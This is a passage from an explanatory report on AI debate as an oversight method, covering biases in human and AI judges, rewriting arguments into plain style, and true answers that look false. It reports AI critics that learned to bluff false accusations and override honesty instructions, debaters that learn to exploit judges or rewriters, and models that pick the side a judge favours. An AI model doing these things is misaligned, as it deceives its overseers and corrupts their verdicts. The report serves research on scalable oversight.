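Because of the screening, the 8.6-point figure covers only rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. This is a smaller problem than it first appears, because training also selects for whatever works, and much more strongly. In the manipulated debates, the side with the rhetoric won 174 of 297 verdicts, so rewards based on those verdicts would have reinforced the rhetoric.

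The researchers didn't train any debaters, though. They told the models which rhetoric to use, and they acknowledge that their results don't show whether training would produce it. They also write that debate "is not a hopeless endeavor", which fits the evidence better than "compromised" does. The study found a weakness that a debater could exploit, but it did not find that this weakness makes lies win more often than the truth when both sides can respond.

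### Known biases of human and AI judges

Most debate training uses AI judges, so their biases matter at least as much. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) changed one irrelevant feature of a pair of answers at a time and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they asked again without changing anything. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 AI judges on about 541,000 judgments. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) compared people and AI models as judges of spoken conversations.

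| What sways the judge | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Little effect in *MTalk-Bench* | Swapping the answers changes at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five judges from 2026, against 37 and 21 for two from 2024 (Lukassen and colleagues) |
| Length | A 12.9% bias towards longer responses in *MTalk-Bench* | A 17.3% bias in *MTalk-Bench*, but almost none in Norman and colleagues; the 2026 judges penalise padding (Lukassen and colleagues) |
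| Authority | Not tested in these studies | Invented citations count against a good answer (Lukassen and colleagues) |
| Emotional tone | Not tested in these studies | No weaker in 2026 judges than in those from 2024 (Lukassen and colleagues) |
| Claims that most people agree | Not tested in these studies | Little effect on 2026 judges (Lukassen and colleagues) |
| The judge's own style | Not tested in these studies | Judges rank their own answers 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than other judges do (Ansari and colleagues) |

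People also favour conclusions they already believe. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues examine this problem in human oversight of AI. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that flattery and appeals to pity can also sway AI judges.

Liu and colleagues report an order effect in people too. Their judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. Readers' votes suggest that the pairs were about equally hard, which makes an order effect more plausible, but four stories are too few to confirm it.

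Order bias varies between AI judges, so the average can be a poor guide to a particular judge. Norman and colleagues measured this bias as how far a judge was from choosing each position half the time. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for a small Qwen model, which therefore favoured one position about 69% of the time. A judge's bias can also depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 in that study. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose whichever answer came second.

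Asking a judge repeatedly doesn't remove order bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time but still had an order bias of 0.125. Averaging several votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, also leaves any bias all the votes share.

The order of the answers matters most when the judge can't tell which is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four AI judges agreed with the reference answer on 60 to 69% of the pairs where swapping the answers didn't change the verdict, but on only 47 to 51% of those where it did. This resembles the detective debates, in which people had little information to judge by and rhetoric made a difference.

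Emotional tone doesn't follow this pattern. Lukassen and colleagues also tested models that return a probability instead of written reasoning, and a change of tone reversed even their confident verdicts. On questions with definite answers, the ordinary AI judges from 2026 chose the better response 94 to 98% of the time, but only 77 to 84% of the time after the researchers padded one of the responses or changed its tone. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, which would justify part of the drop.

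If judges were biased against citations, a debater wouldn't gain by inventing sources, but it might learn during training to leave out real ones. Lukassen and colleagues used only invented citations, some of them implausible, so it is unclear whether their judges would also distrust genuine ones.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure a judge's preference for its own style. A judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge chooses its own wrong answers with how often it chooses equally weak answers from another model. Ansari and colleagues instead compared how different judges ranked the same answer, which rules out differences in answer quality but not differences in the judges' standards for a good answer. A judge's preference for its own style should help both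 sides equally when copies of one model debate each other, but it could lead the judge to accept more solutions, both right and wrong, when it assesses a single solution from a closely related model.

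## Removing rhetoric by rewriting arguments or restricting their form

If bold type or an indignant tone can change a verdict, one remedy is to hide it from the judge. In style normalization, a separate model rewrites both sides' arguments in the same plain style, and the judge reads only the rewritten versions. A restricted format limits what debaters may submit, for example to quotations, numbered claims, entries in a fixed form or single pieces of evidence.

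### From an emotive critique to a plain one

Suppose a proposer has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 and answers 53. The right answer is 47, because six numbers are multiples of both and the proposer counted them twice. The rewriter takes the critic's reply one sentence at a time, drops whatever isn't about the mathematics, and restates the rest.

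| The critic's sentence | Plain version | What the judge loses |
|---|---|---|
| This so-called solution is a CATASTROPHIC failure. | (dropped) | Nothing she could check |
| It counts 15, 30 and every other multiple of both numbers TWICE! | The solution counts multiples of both 3 and 5 twice, for example 15 and 30. | The sign that this is the main objection |
| I listed all six of them, so I am certain. | There are six such numbers. | The critic's confidence, and the reason for it |
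| It may also have miscounted the multiples of 5, though I haven't checked. | The solution may miscount the multiples of 5. | The admission that this is a guess |
| No competent judge could accept this. | (dropped) | Nothing she could check |

The valid objection is now easier to find, but the incorrect guess about the multiples of 5 looks almost as serious. A judge who checks that guess first may decide that the critic is unreliable.

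Now suppose the proposer had answered 47 and the critic had bluffed in the same words. The rewriter would turn the bluff into the same sober sentence about double counting, removing the capital letters. Those capitals might have warned the judge, since a critic who has found a real error has less need of them. In the Google DeepMind runs with a weak judge, the critics did put their false accusations in bold and capitals. The clue might not last even without normalization, because debaters would stop using capitals once judges counted capitals against them.

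The rewriter could also drop claims it judges false. It would then act as a second judge, and the debaters would have a reason to fool it too.

### How much of the bias goes away

Formatting is the easiest rhetorical feature to remove, and it strongly sways some AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five AI models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold type. The formatted version's share of verdicts exceeded the plain version's by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73 to 97% of the time. A simple program can remove formatting without changing any words, so this part of normalization carries little risk.

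Changing the wording is harder. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly, though it uses consumer complaints about American financial companies instead of debates. Two AI models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles typical of people of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Those two models and a third then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. GPT-4o-mini was slightly more generous to complaints in the style of educated or wealthier people.

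Priest then had a model rewrite 18,000 of these texts in one plain, polite, chronological style before the decision. In GPT-4o-mini's decisions, this shrank the gap between education levels by 94% and the gap between social classes by 87%. GPT-4o-mini still responded to changes in the facts 96 to 102% as strongly as before. With a second decision model, however, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps, so a style that is neutral for one judge may not be for another.

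Two versions of the same complaint also still led to different decisions sometimes, no less often than before, perhaps because the rewriter seldom gave them the same wording. Only 799 of the 55,800 standardized texts were identical to another. The original bias was also tiny, with groups' rates of receiving money differing by at most half a percentage point. Unlike debaters in training, the people who wrote the complaints hadn't spent thousands of rounds learning what sways the model.

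A smaller test suggests that some judgments barely depend on wording, though the reasoning it paraphrased wasn't written to persuade. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), two AI judges had to find the step where a piece of work went wrong. When another model paraphrased the reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%. Neither change was significant.

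Nobody appears to have tested style normalization inside debate training. Arcadia Alignment varied the number of turns and how strongly it optimized each side. Kenton and colleagues tried word limits and numbered steps. In both studies, the judge read the debaters' own words.

### When the plain version misleads just as well

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a rewriter could help. In its experiment, 14 AI models judged answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. The judges saw some answers alone, some with a plain explanation, and some with an explanation that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

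| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| A plain explanation | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| A persuasive explanation | 87.4% | 70.1% |

Rewriting every persuasive explanation in plain language would have made almost no difference to these judges. Other models rated how rhetorical each technique was, and the ratings did not correlate with how many wrong answers the technique led judges to accept. Threats worked about as well as dense information. Generic text that didn't address the particular question made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, so they were apparently persuaded by specific reasons to believe it.

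However, the rhetoric was fairly mild. Even the most rhetorical technique scored below 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the experiment provides little evidence about the capital letters and accusations that critics learn to use in training. The judges also didn't hear from an opponent.

In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues changed only an argument's style to add jargon or fallacies, but they also changed the plan for its content to add length or anchoring. A rewriter could translate the jargon into plain language but would keep the second reason in the longer version. Length and anchoring had larger estimated effects than jargon and fallacies, though the study was too small to distinguish the effects.

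Fallacies are hard to handle by rewriting. If a debater concludes from one outburst that a suspect is a thief, a faithful rewriter has to keep the inference, because removing it would mean judging the argument.

Rewriting arguments in plain language would remove the emotive language used by the critics that learned to bluff about mathematics, but not most of their other tricks. They could still say that a solution falls short of a complete proof, attribute an invented quotation to it, or reverse their verdict in the last turn.

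### Correcting the score instead of the text

Developers can leave the arguments alone and adjust the verdict. Soumik mentions length-controlled win rates, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for comparing chatbots. The idea is to estimate how much extra length helps an answer and then predict how the comparison would have gone at equal length. In a simple version, the log-odds that a side wins are

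s + βd,

where s is the strength of its case, d is how many hundred words longer its text is, and β is the judge's bonus for each extra hundred. Suppose that β is 0.2 and a side wins 60% of verdicts with 200 extra words. Its log-odds are about 0.4, all of which comes from length, so the corrected win rate is 50%.

This correction can't introduce factual errors, because it leaves the arguments unchanged. But if true answers need more words than false ones, some of the bonus for length is deserved, and removing it penalizes true answers. The correction also covers only the features that somebody thought to measure, so debaters can exploit the rest. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) found in *Turning Bias into Bugs* that answers whose style had been optimized for a particular AI judge could get past standard corrections of this kind.

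Telling the judge to disregard style takes even less work. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs its judge to ignore presentation and restate each argument in its strongest form, so the judge does the rewriting itself. Kenton and colleagues also told their judge to ignore persuasive language, but the critics in their study still won verdicts by using it.

### Debating with pixels alone

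The 2018 handwritten-digit experiment restricted arguments about as far as possible. The debaters couldn't write anything, so there was no tone or formatting to remove. Each named a digit, and then they took turns revealing real pixels, three each in the longer game.

Irving and colleagues modeled a liar who has to name a digit in advance. For each image, they played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar won the image if it won any of those games. The honest side's 88.9% win rate with six pixels is therefore the share of images on which it won all nine games.

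An honest debater who has to beat nine false digits faces a test about as hard as choosing among ten digits, even though choosing between two is easier. The improvement over the judge's 59.4% accuracy with random pixels is therefore more meaningful than it might seem.

The results also depended on who moved first:

| Pixels | Liar names its digit in advance | Honest side wins when it moves first | Honest side wins when the liar moves first |
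|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |

The advantage of moving second was about 3 percentage points when the liar had to commit, and 14 to 17 when it didn't. Kovařík and Carey treat a large effect of speaking order as a warning sign that a debate isn't tracking the truth. By that measure, commitment made the game much more trustworthy. A debate in words could use the same rule and still allow prose if each side had to enter its answer and main reason in a fixed field before seeing the other's.

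Even so, liars who committed to a false digit won about one image in nine with six pixels. They used no rhetoric and showed only genuine pixels, choosing ones that fitted the false digit. The format also kept the honest side from revealing the dark pixels that would have refuted some of the lies.

Restricted formats in language have the same weakness. Allowing only quotations worked well in the story debates by Khan and colleagues, where one line can settle a question. It would work badly for a mathematical proof, where the judge has all the text and needs someone to explain what is wrong with it. A short form might be enough for that explanation, since most of the benefit in the debates about programs and puzzles by Elasky and colleagues came from the critic's first assessment. For a program, the form could ask for an input that makes the program fail, which the judge can then test.

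Some restrictions are too loose to have much effect. Labeling a claim, for example, doesn't by itself make it easier to check. Michael and colleagues told GPT-4 to organize its arguments into claims, sub-claims and objections, but human judges were no more accurate with its debates than with its consultancies. That is more likely because GPT-4 was a weak debater than because the format was too loose.

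### How facts persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuade people mostly by means other than style, so rewriting their arguments would do less for truth than if style were the main cause. The study, mentioned earlier because its AI systems beat canvassers and champion debaters, covers 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

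The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers coached the debaters for about eight hours. In a separate condition, they made the AI write short messages and wait before sending them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Checkable claims per conversation | Change in people's ratings, compared with a neutral chat |
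|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | about 37 | about 14 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | about 12 | about 10 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | about 5 | about 10 points |

When the AI was limited to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their enjoyment of the conversation fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders did, so a rewriter would have had few to delete, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce the AI's lead.

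The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims. The figure of five for the coached debaters follows from the published increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching. The researchers also changed speed and length together, so we can't tell how much each mattered. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that content matters. Copies of one AI advocate argued legal cases against each other before an AI judge, and giving one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case had a small effect on who won.

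Most worrying for debate, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These people had no opponent to point out false claims, and a rewriter that faithfully preserves content wouldn't point them out either. It would pass on all 37 claims, including the false and selective ones.

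A length limit reduces the number of claims, but proportionally less than it reduces the number of words. The published averages imply that the AI made one checkable claim for every 52 words when it could write freely and one for every 29 when its length was limited. Under the limit, it wrote about 80% fewer words and made about two-thirds fewer claims, but its persuasive effect fell by only about 30%. At one claim per 29 words, a 100-word critique has room for three claims.

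Equal word limits can still favor a debater who makes false claims, because refuting a claim often takes more words than making it. If a false claim takes 30 words and a refutation takes 60, a debater can make four false claims in 120 words and its opponent can answer only two. Limiting each turn to one objection would address this more directly. It would also force a critic to pick its best objection, instead of raising several bad ones first and losing the judge's trust, as Arcadia Alignment's critics sometimes did. But a solution with several small flaws may then look better than it is.

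### Debaters that write for the rewriter

A rewriter adds another model to training that can make mistakes. Priest had two AI models compare rewritten complaints with the originals. One reported that 3.3% of the rewrites changed a fact in a way that could affect the outcome, and the other reported 11.7%. Most of the rewrites imitated a social group's style, so rewriting in a plain style might cause fewer or more of these changes. But if the same rates held for each rewrite of a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, and errors were independent, about 10% to 31% of debates would contain at least one such change.

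Rewriters can also favour one side. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked AI models to improve argumentative texts, and the models made them shorter, more coherent and more persuasive. A rewriter told to be neutral may still make arguments clearer, which would help a muddled false argument more than a clear true one.

If the same model rewrites both sides of a debate, both texts at least share that model's habits. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this principle to measure what reward models prefer. It rewrites twice and compares two rewritten texts, because comparing an original with a rewrite would mix the effect of the feature being measured with side effects of the rewriting. A debate would have the same problem if the critique were rewritten but the solution were left in the proposer's own words.

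Confidence is difficult to handle fairly. Priest instructed the rewriter to preserve how certain each claim was, which would have kept the critic's admission in the example above that it was only guessing. But a bluffing critic can then say that it is certain. Irving and colleagues suggested having debaters state their confidence in each point of an argument that combines weak evidence, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence in it. A number in a fixed field would survive any rewriting. To stop debaters from always entering 99%, the reward would have to penalize overconfidence, but during training the number can only be compared with the judge's verdict.

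The debaters would also adapt to the rewriter, even without seeing the rewritten text, because they can learn from the reward which phrasings win. Suppose the rewriter often shortens "arguably skips a step" to "skips a step". A critic could then make a cautious claim that the judge reads as a firm one, and training would reinforce the cautious wording without anyone intending it. An error that the debaters can trigger is therefore worse than a random one, as with a checker that accepts any answer containing a certain word.

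Developers could make such quirks less rewarding by using several rewriters. Priest tried a version of this, rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and averaging the results. Scores for different versions of the same complaint varied about a fifth less, but disagreement about who should get money fell by less than one percentage point. Choosing a rewriter at random for each debate might work better against debaters that are learning, since a phrase that fools one rewriter would work only some of the time. It wouldn't help against a mistake that all the rewriters make.

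## Debates in which the true answer looks false

Some true conclusions sound wrong however plainly a debater states them. The story debates avoided this problem because their judges began with almost no opinion. On many other questions, the judge already has an opinion, and an honest debater may have to change it to win.

### The Monty Hall problem before a sceptical judge

In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant chooses among three doors, one with a car behind it and two with goats. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, opens door 3 and offers a switch to door 2. Switching wins the car two times out of three, because the first pick is wrong that often, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the other closed door. Most people think switching makes no difference.

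Suppose Alice defends the true answer and Bob says that switching wins half the time. The judge thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice is right, so the odds are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if Alice is right) / (probability of the evidence if Bob is right).

Alice therefore needs evidence that is nine times as likely if she is right than if she is wrong just to bring the judge to even odds. The same evidence would make a judge with no initial opinion 90% sure of the truth. To make the sceptical judge 90% sure, the evidence would have to be 81 times as likely.

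Alice could suggest playing the game and switching every time. Each win multiplies her odds by 4/3 (a probability of 2/3 if she is right, divided by 1/2 if Bob is), and each loss multiplies them by 2/3. If switching wins 26 games out of 39, exactly as she predicted, the total effect is

(4/3)²⁶ × (2/3)¹³ ≈ 9.1.

After 39 games the judge is still undecided. It takes about 78 to make her 90% sure.

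Most debates aren't about a game that the judge can play to check the answer, so Alice has only arguments. Bob can argue in one sentence that two doors are closed and one hides the car, so each has an even chance. He can also truthfully say that switching would win only half the time if the host had opened a door at random and happened to reveal a goat. Alice then has to explain why the host's knowledge matters, and the judge may think she is making excuses.

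The judge's scepticism is sensible on average. If only one in ten claims that sound this strange is true, she should start at odds of 1 to 9, and a judge who gave every strange claim an even chance would accept many more false ones. But her scepticism also counts against the strange claims that are true.

### What training would reward

Suppose that, after Bob's replies, Alice's case is three times as likely to look this good if she is right as if she is wrong. The judge's odds on Alice's answer, which is the true one, go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9. The debate therefore moves the judge closer to the truth, raising her confidence in the true answer from 10% to 25%. But if the debaters are rewarded according to the judge's confidence, Alice earns 0.25 and Bob earns 0.75. If the judge simply picks a winner, Bob wins.

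In the earlier logistic model, the judge's initial doubt subtracts log 9, or about 2.2, from the weight of the evidence. The truth wins less than half the time here, so a model that chooses its own answers would learn to argue that switching makes no difference. It could still know the right answer, since training only teaches it what to say to this judge.

The habit of abandoning true answers that look false could also be hard to reverse. Many people who doubt that switching doors helps in the three-door Monty Hall problem accept it when there are a hundred doors and the host opens 98 that hide no prize. A model that gives up on the true answer early in training may never discover that the hundred-door explanation wins debates, because it seldom argues for that answer. Developers could keep models arguing for both answers by assigning one debater to each, which doesn't require knowing which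 is right.

### Whether more rounds help

Suppose Alice defends a true answer that the judge initially thinks has a 10% chance of being right. If each of her arguments triples the odds and each of Bob's replies halves them, every exchange multiplies the odds by 1.5. The judge's confidence in the truth rises to 27% after three exchanges, 46% after five and 56% after six, so the debate rewards Bob if it stops after three exchanges but Alice if it continues for six. A counterintuitive truth may therefore need a longer debate than an obvious one.

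This assumes that Alice always has something new to say. If she starts repeating herself, her arguments stop raising the odds, while Bob's replies may still lower them. If his replies are as convincing as her arguments, the judge stays at 10% no matter how long they talk. A judge who is sure that the conclusion is false may also treat a good argument for it as a clever trick, in which case the judge's initial belief affects how she weighs the evidence as well as where she starts.

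There is little direct evidence about how the length of a debate affects accuracy. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people questioned an AI assistant about factual matters. Each extra turn of conversation was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct final answer. However, people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, which may explain the association, and the assistant had no opponent, as it would in a debate.

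### Persuasion without an opponent

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues show that the truth can have little advantage in persuasion. In the first experiment, participants' average belief started at 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, so neither side had much of an initial advantage. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference was not significant, although an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories across all four experiments as false. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

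If true and false arguments are equally persuasive when both answers start at even odds, an answer that starts at odds of 1 to 9 has no obvious way to catch up.

This changed when the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the conspiracies by 4.6 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did try, its effect was about 64% as large as before the instruction. It could still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

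Debate training couldn't rely on this instruction, because the rewards can override it. In the Google DeepMind runs, the rewards overrode an instruction telling critics to be honest.

Costello and colleagues also tested a correction, the closest their study came to including an opponent. After the AI had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the AI promoted the theory. This suggests that refutations can be very effective. But the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and nobody defended the theory against the correction. In a debate, each side says the other is wrong, and the judge has to decide which to believe.

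### What an opponent changes

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied live debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, to assess specific claims. Copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources acted as debaters or consultants for three rounds, and judges could question them.

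Judge accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage was 4.7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.2). The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of climate claims and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10%.

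Mainstream judges weren't much more accurate to begin with, because a sound general view can lead to a wrong answer on a particular claim. Someone who rightly believes that masks work might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, on which people's beliefs should be weaker. Their October 2026 study involved 507 people in five set-ups. It mainly compared 92 people who read a three-round debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with 80 who questioned a consultant. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and then lost interest. The first answer is true, but it looks false to anyone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The honest debater cited Concorde. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something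 that doesn't functionally exist," which is a sensible argument to a judge who has never heard of Concorde.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy still raised people's confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, versus 58 to 68 for debate.

The people who read debates started with accuracy below 50%, so it would probably have risen somewhat even if they had changed their answers at random. The published figures imply that 23 of them changed their answers, 19 to the correct one. Random changes would have produced 13 or 14 such corrections, so the low starting accuracy doesn't explain the whole gain.

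The average combines two groups of judges with very different results. Those who started with the right general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Those who started with the wrong one went from 20.0% to 44.4%, a larger gain, but most of their verdicts were still wrong. A developer whose judges all shared the misconception might reward the false answer more often than the true one. But only 45 judges started with the wrong belief, so the real figure for them could be above 50%.

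The next table compares people who began with the wrong answer to those who began with the right one. The first row is derived from Carro and colleagues' published counts. The other rows show Rahman and colleagues' results, grouped by the judge's initial confidence.

| Judges | Wrong at first, right after debate | Wrong at first, right after consultancy | Right at first, wrong after debate | Right at first, wrong after consultancy |
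|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | 35.2% | 41.0% | 10.5% | 43.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, low confidence | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Rahman and colleagues, moderate confidence | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues, strong confidence | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

In both studies, having an opponent mainly kept judges who started with the true answer from being talked out of it. It didn't clearly help judges give up a false answer, so it does little for an honest debater whose answer looks false.

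This is partly because an honest consultant has no opponent. When judges in the COVID-19 study started with the wrong answer and the consultant defended the right one, 75% of them accepted it. An honest debater has to persuade the same judges while an opponent argues that their first answer was right.

The table also shows that the handicap grew with the judge's confidence. Debates corrected 61.5% of the mistaken judges who weren't very sure, but only a third of those who were very sure. Harder claims may have caused both the confidence and the failed corrections, so confidence may not fully explain the difference.

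### Whether people learned something more general

A judge who has really learned that Concorde existed should also do better on other questions about supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a passenger flight or a test flight.

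People were right 50.6% of the time before reading the debate and 58.4% afterwards. The later figure was not significantly better than chance, and part of the rise could be due to easier questions, since the questions before and after were different. It was almost the same as people's accuracy on the question they had read a debate about, which would fit real learning, but the study was too small to establish this.

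The researchers also wrote the statements themselves without having experts in each field check them.

### AI judges that became more convinced

When the AI judges were given no starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew many of the answers, so the debates could help them less.

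Carro and colleagues then instructed AI judges to hold either the right or the wrong general belief about each topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debates raised the accuracy of judges with the right belief from 91.2% to 97.1%, but lowered the accuracy of judges with the wrong belief from 10.9% to 3.9%.

The same debates pushed the two groups further apart. The simple odds calculation for Monty Hall can't produce this result, because it multiplies every judge's odds by the same number. These judges seem to have shown confirmation bias, weighing the arguments according to what they already believed. If human judges did the same, more rounds could leave the honest debater worse off.

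But the AI judges had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it only for sufficiently strong reasons, so some may have kept their answers only to follow those instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its answers more readily, and its accuracy when it started with the wrong belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

### Panels that lost the right answer

Carro and colleagues let AI judges discuss the debate before giving their final answers, which could allow a judge who sees the truth to explain it to the others. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges who held the correct minority view gave it up more often than those who held a wrong one.

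| Panel | Correct minority judges who switched | Wrong minority judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Panels that mixed different models reversed the pattern, though the reversal was clear with seven judges and not significant with three. The judges on these panels also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds caused the reversal.

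When three judges, all copies of one model, were required to agree, panels in which most judges began with the right general belief fell from 92.6% to 81.9% accuracy during discussion, so a misled judge sometimes talked the other two out of the correct answer.

Discussion had less effect on people, who were right 63.0% of the time after reading a debate and 62.2% after talking it over. Voting without discussion looked better. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But when most of a group had started with the wrong general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time. Voting can cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but an honest debater still loses if most of the voters make the same mistake.

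### When the judge knows which answer the AI chose

A true answer can also look false because an AI system has rejected it. If the judge knows that the system is right three times out of four, on that evidence alone the rejected answer has a one in four chance of being true.

Recchia and colleagues studied this with 192 people who answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave probabilities for the answers before and after talking to an AI. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the AI's initial answer was right on exactly three, and told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

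The researchers measured changes in log-odds, given here as multipliers of the odds. Talking to the AI typically multiplied people's odds on its answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. People who had the AI's help were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers, much like in a single-turn debate. This reduced the typical multiplier from about 5 to about 3. It didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did make people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, according to an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

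More time and outside sources didn't remove the bias. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes per question checking the AI's answer online. Afterward, they were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. A list of suggested points to check, written by the same AI, didn't significantly change how often they were right.

Recchia and colleagues didn't test longer debates and stress that their results provide little evidence about them. But they note that a judge should ideally not know which side the AI favours. A debate between two assigned answers can hide this, but a debate between a proposer and a critic reveals it, because the judge knows that the proposer chose the answer under discussion. If she trusts the system, a critic who correctly points out an error starts at a disadvantage.

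### Debaters that choose the judge's side

Debaters can choose answers that will please the judge even without debate training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four AI models 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They first established each model's opinion by asking it repeatedly in different words. Then they described a judge whose character clashed with that opinion and let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge.

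The models in this experiment were more persuasive when they defended what they actually thought than when they argued against it. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective instead of playing the character described to the models. The result seems to support the claim that lying is harder, but the study couldn't measure accuracy because the questions had no agreed answers. The judge may also have shared many of the debaters' opinions, since companies train their models in similar ways. In that case, the debaters may have won by saying what the judge already believed.

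The quality of the writing doesn't explain their success. When another AI model compared arguments by the same debater, it preferred those that went against the debater's own opinion, particularly for clarity and relevance.

Knowing the judge's views doesn't necessarily favour the false side if both debaters know them. Rahman and colleagues also ran their debates with AI judges that imitated the beliefs and backgrounds of the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had a description of them and 77.3% of the time when they didn't. But the debaters were assigned sides, so they couldn't use the description to pick an easier answer. A proposer in training can pick its answer, and it doesn't need a description because it gradually learns from its rewards which answers the judge tends to accept.

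## Debate rules for judges who err systematically

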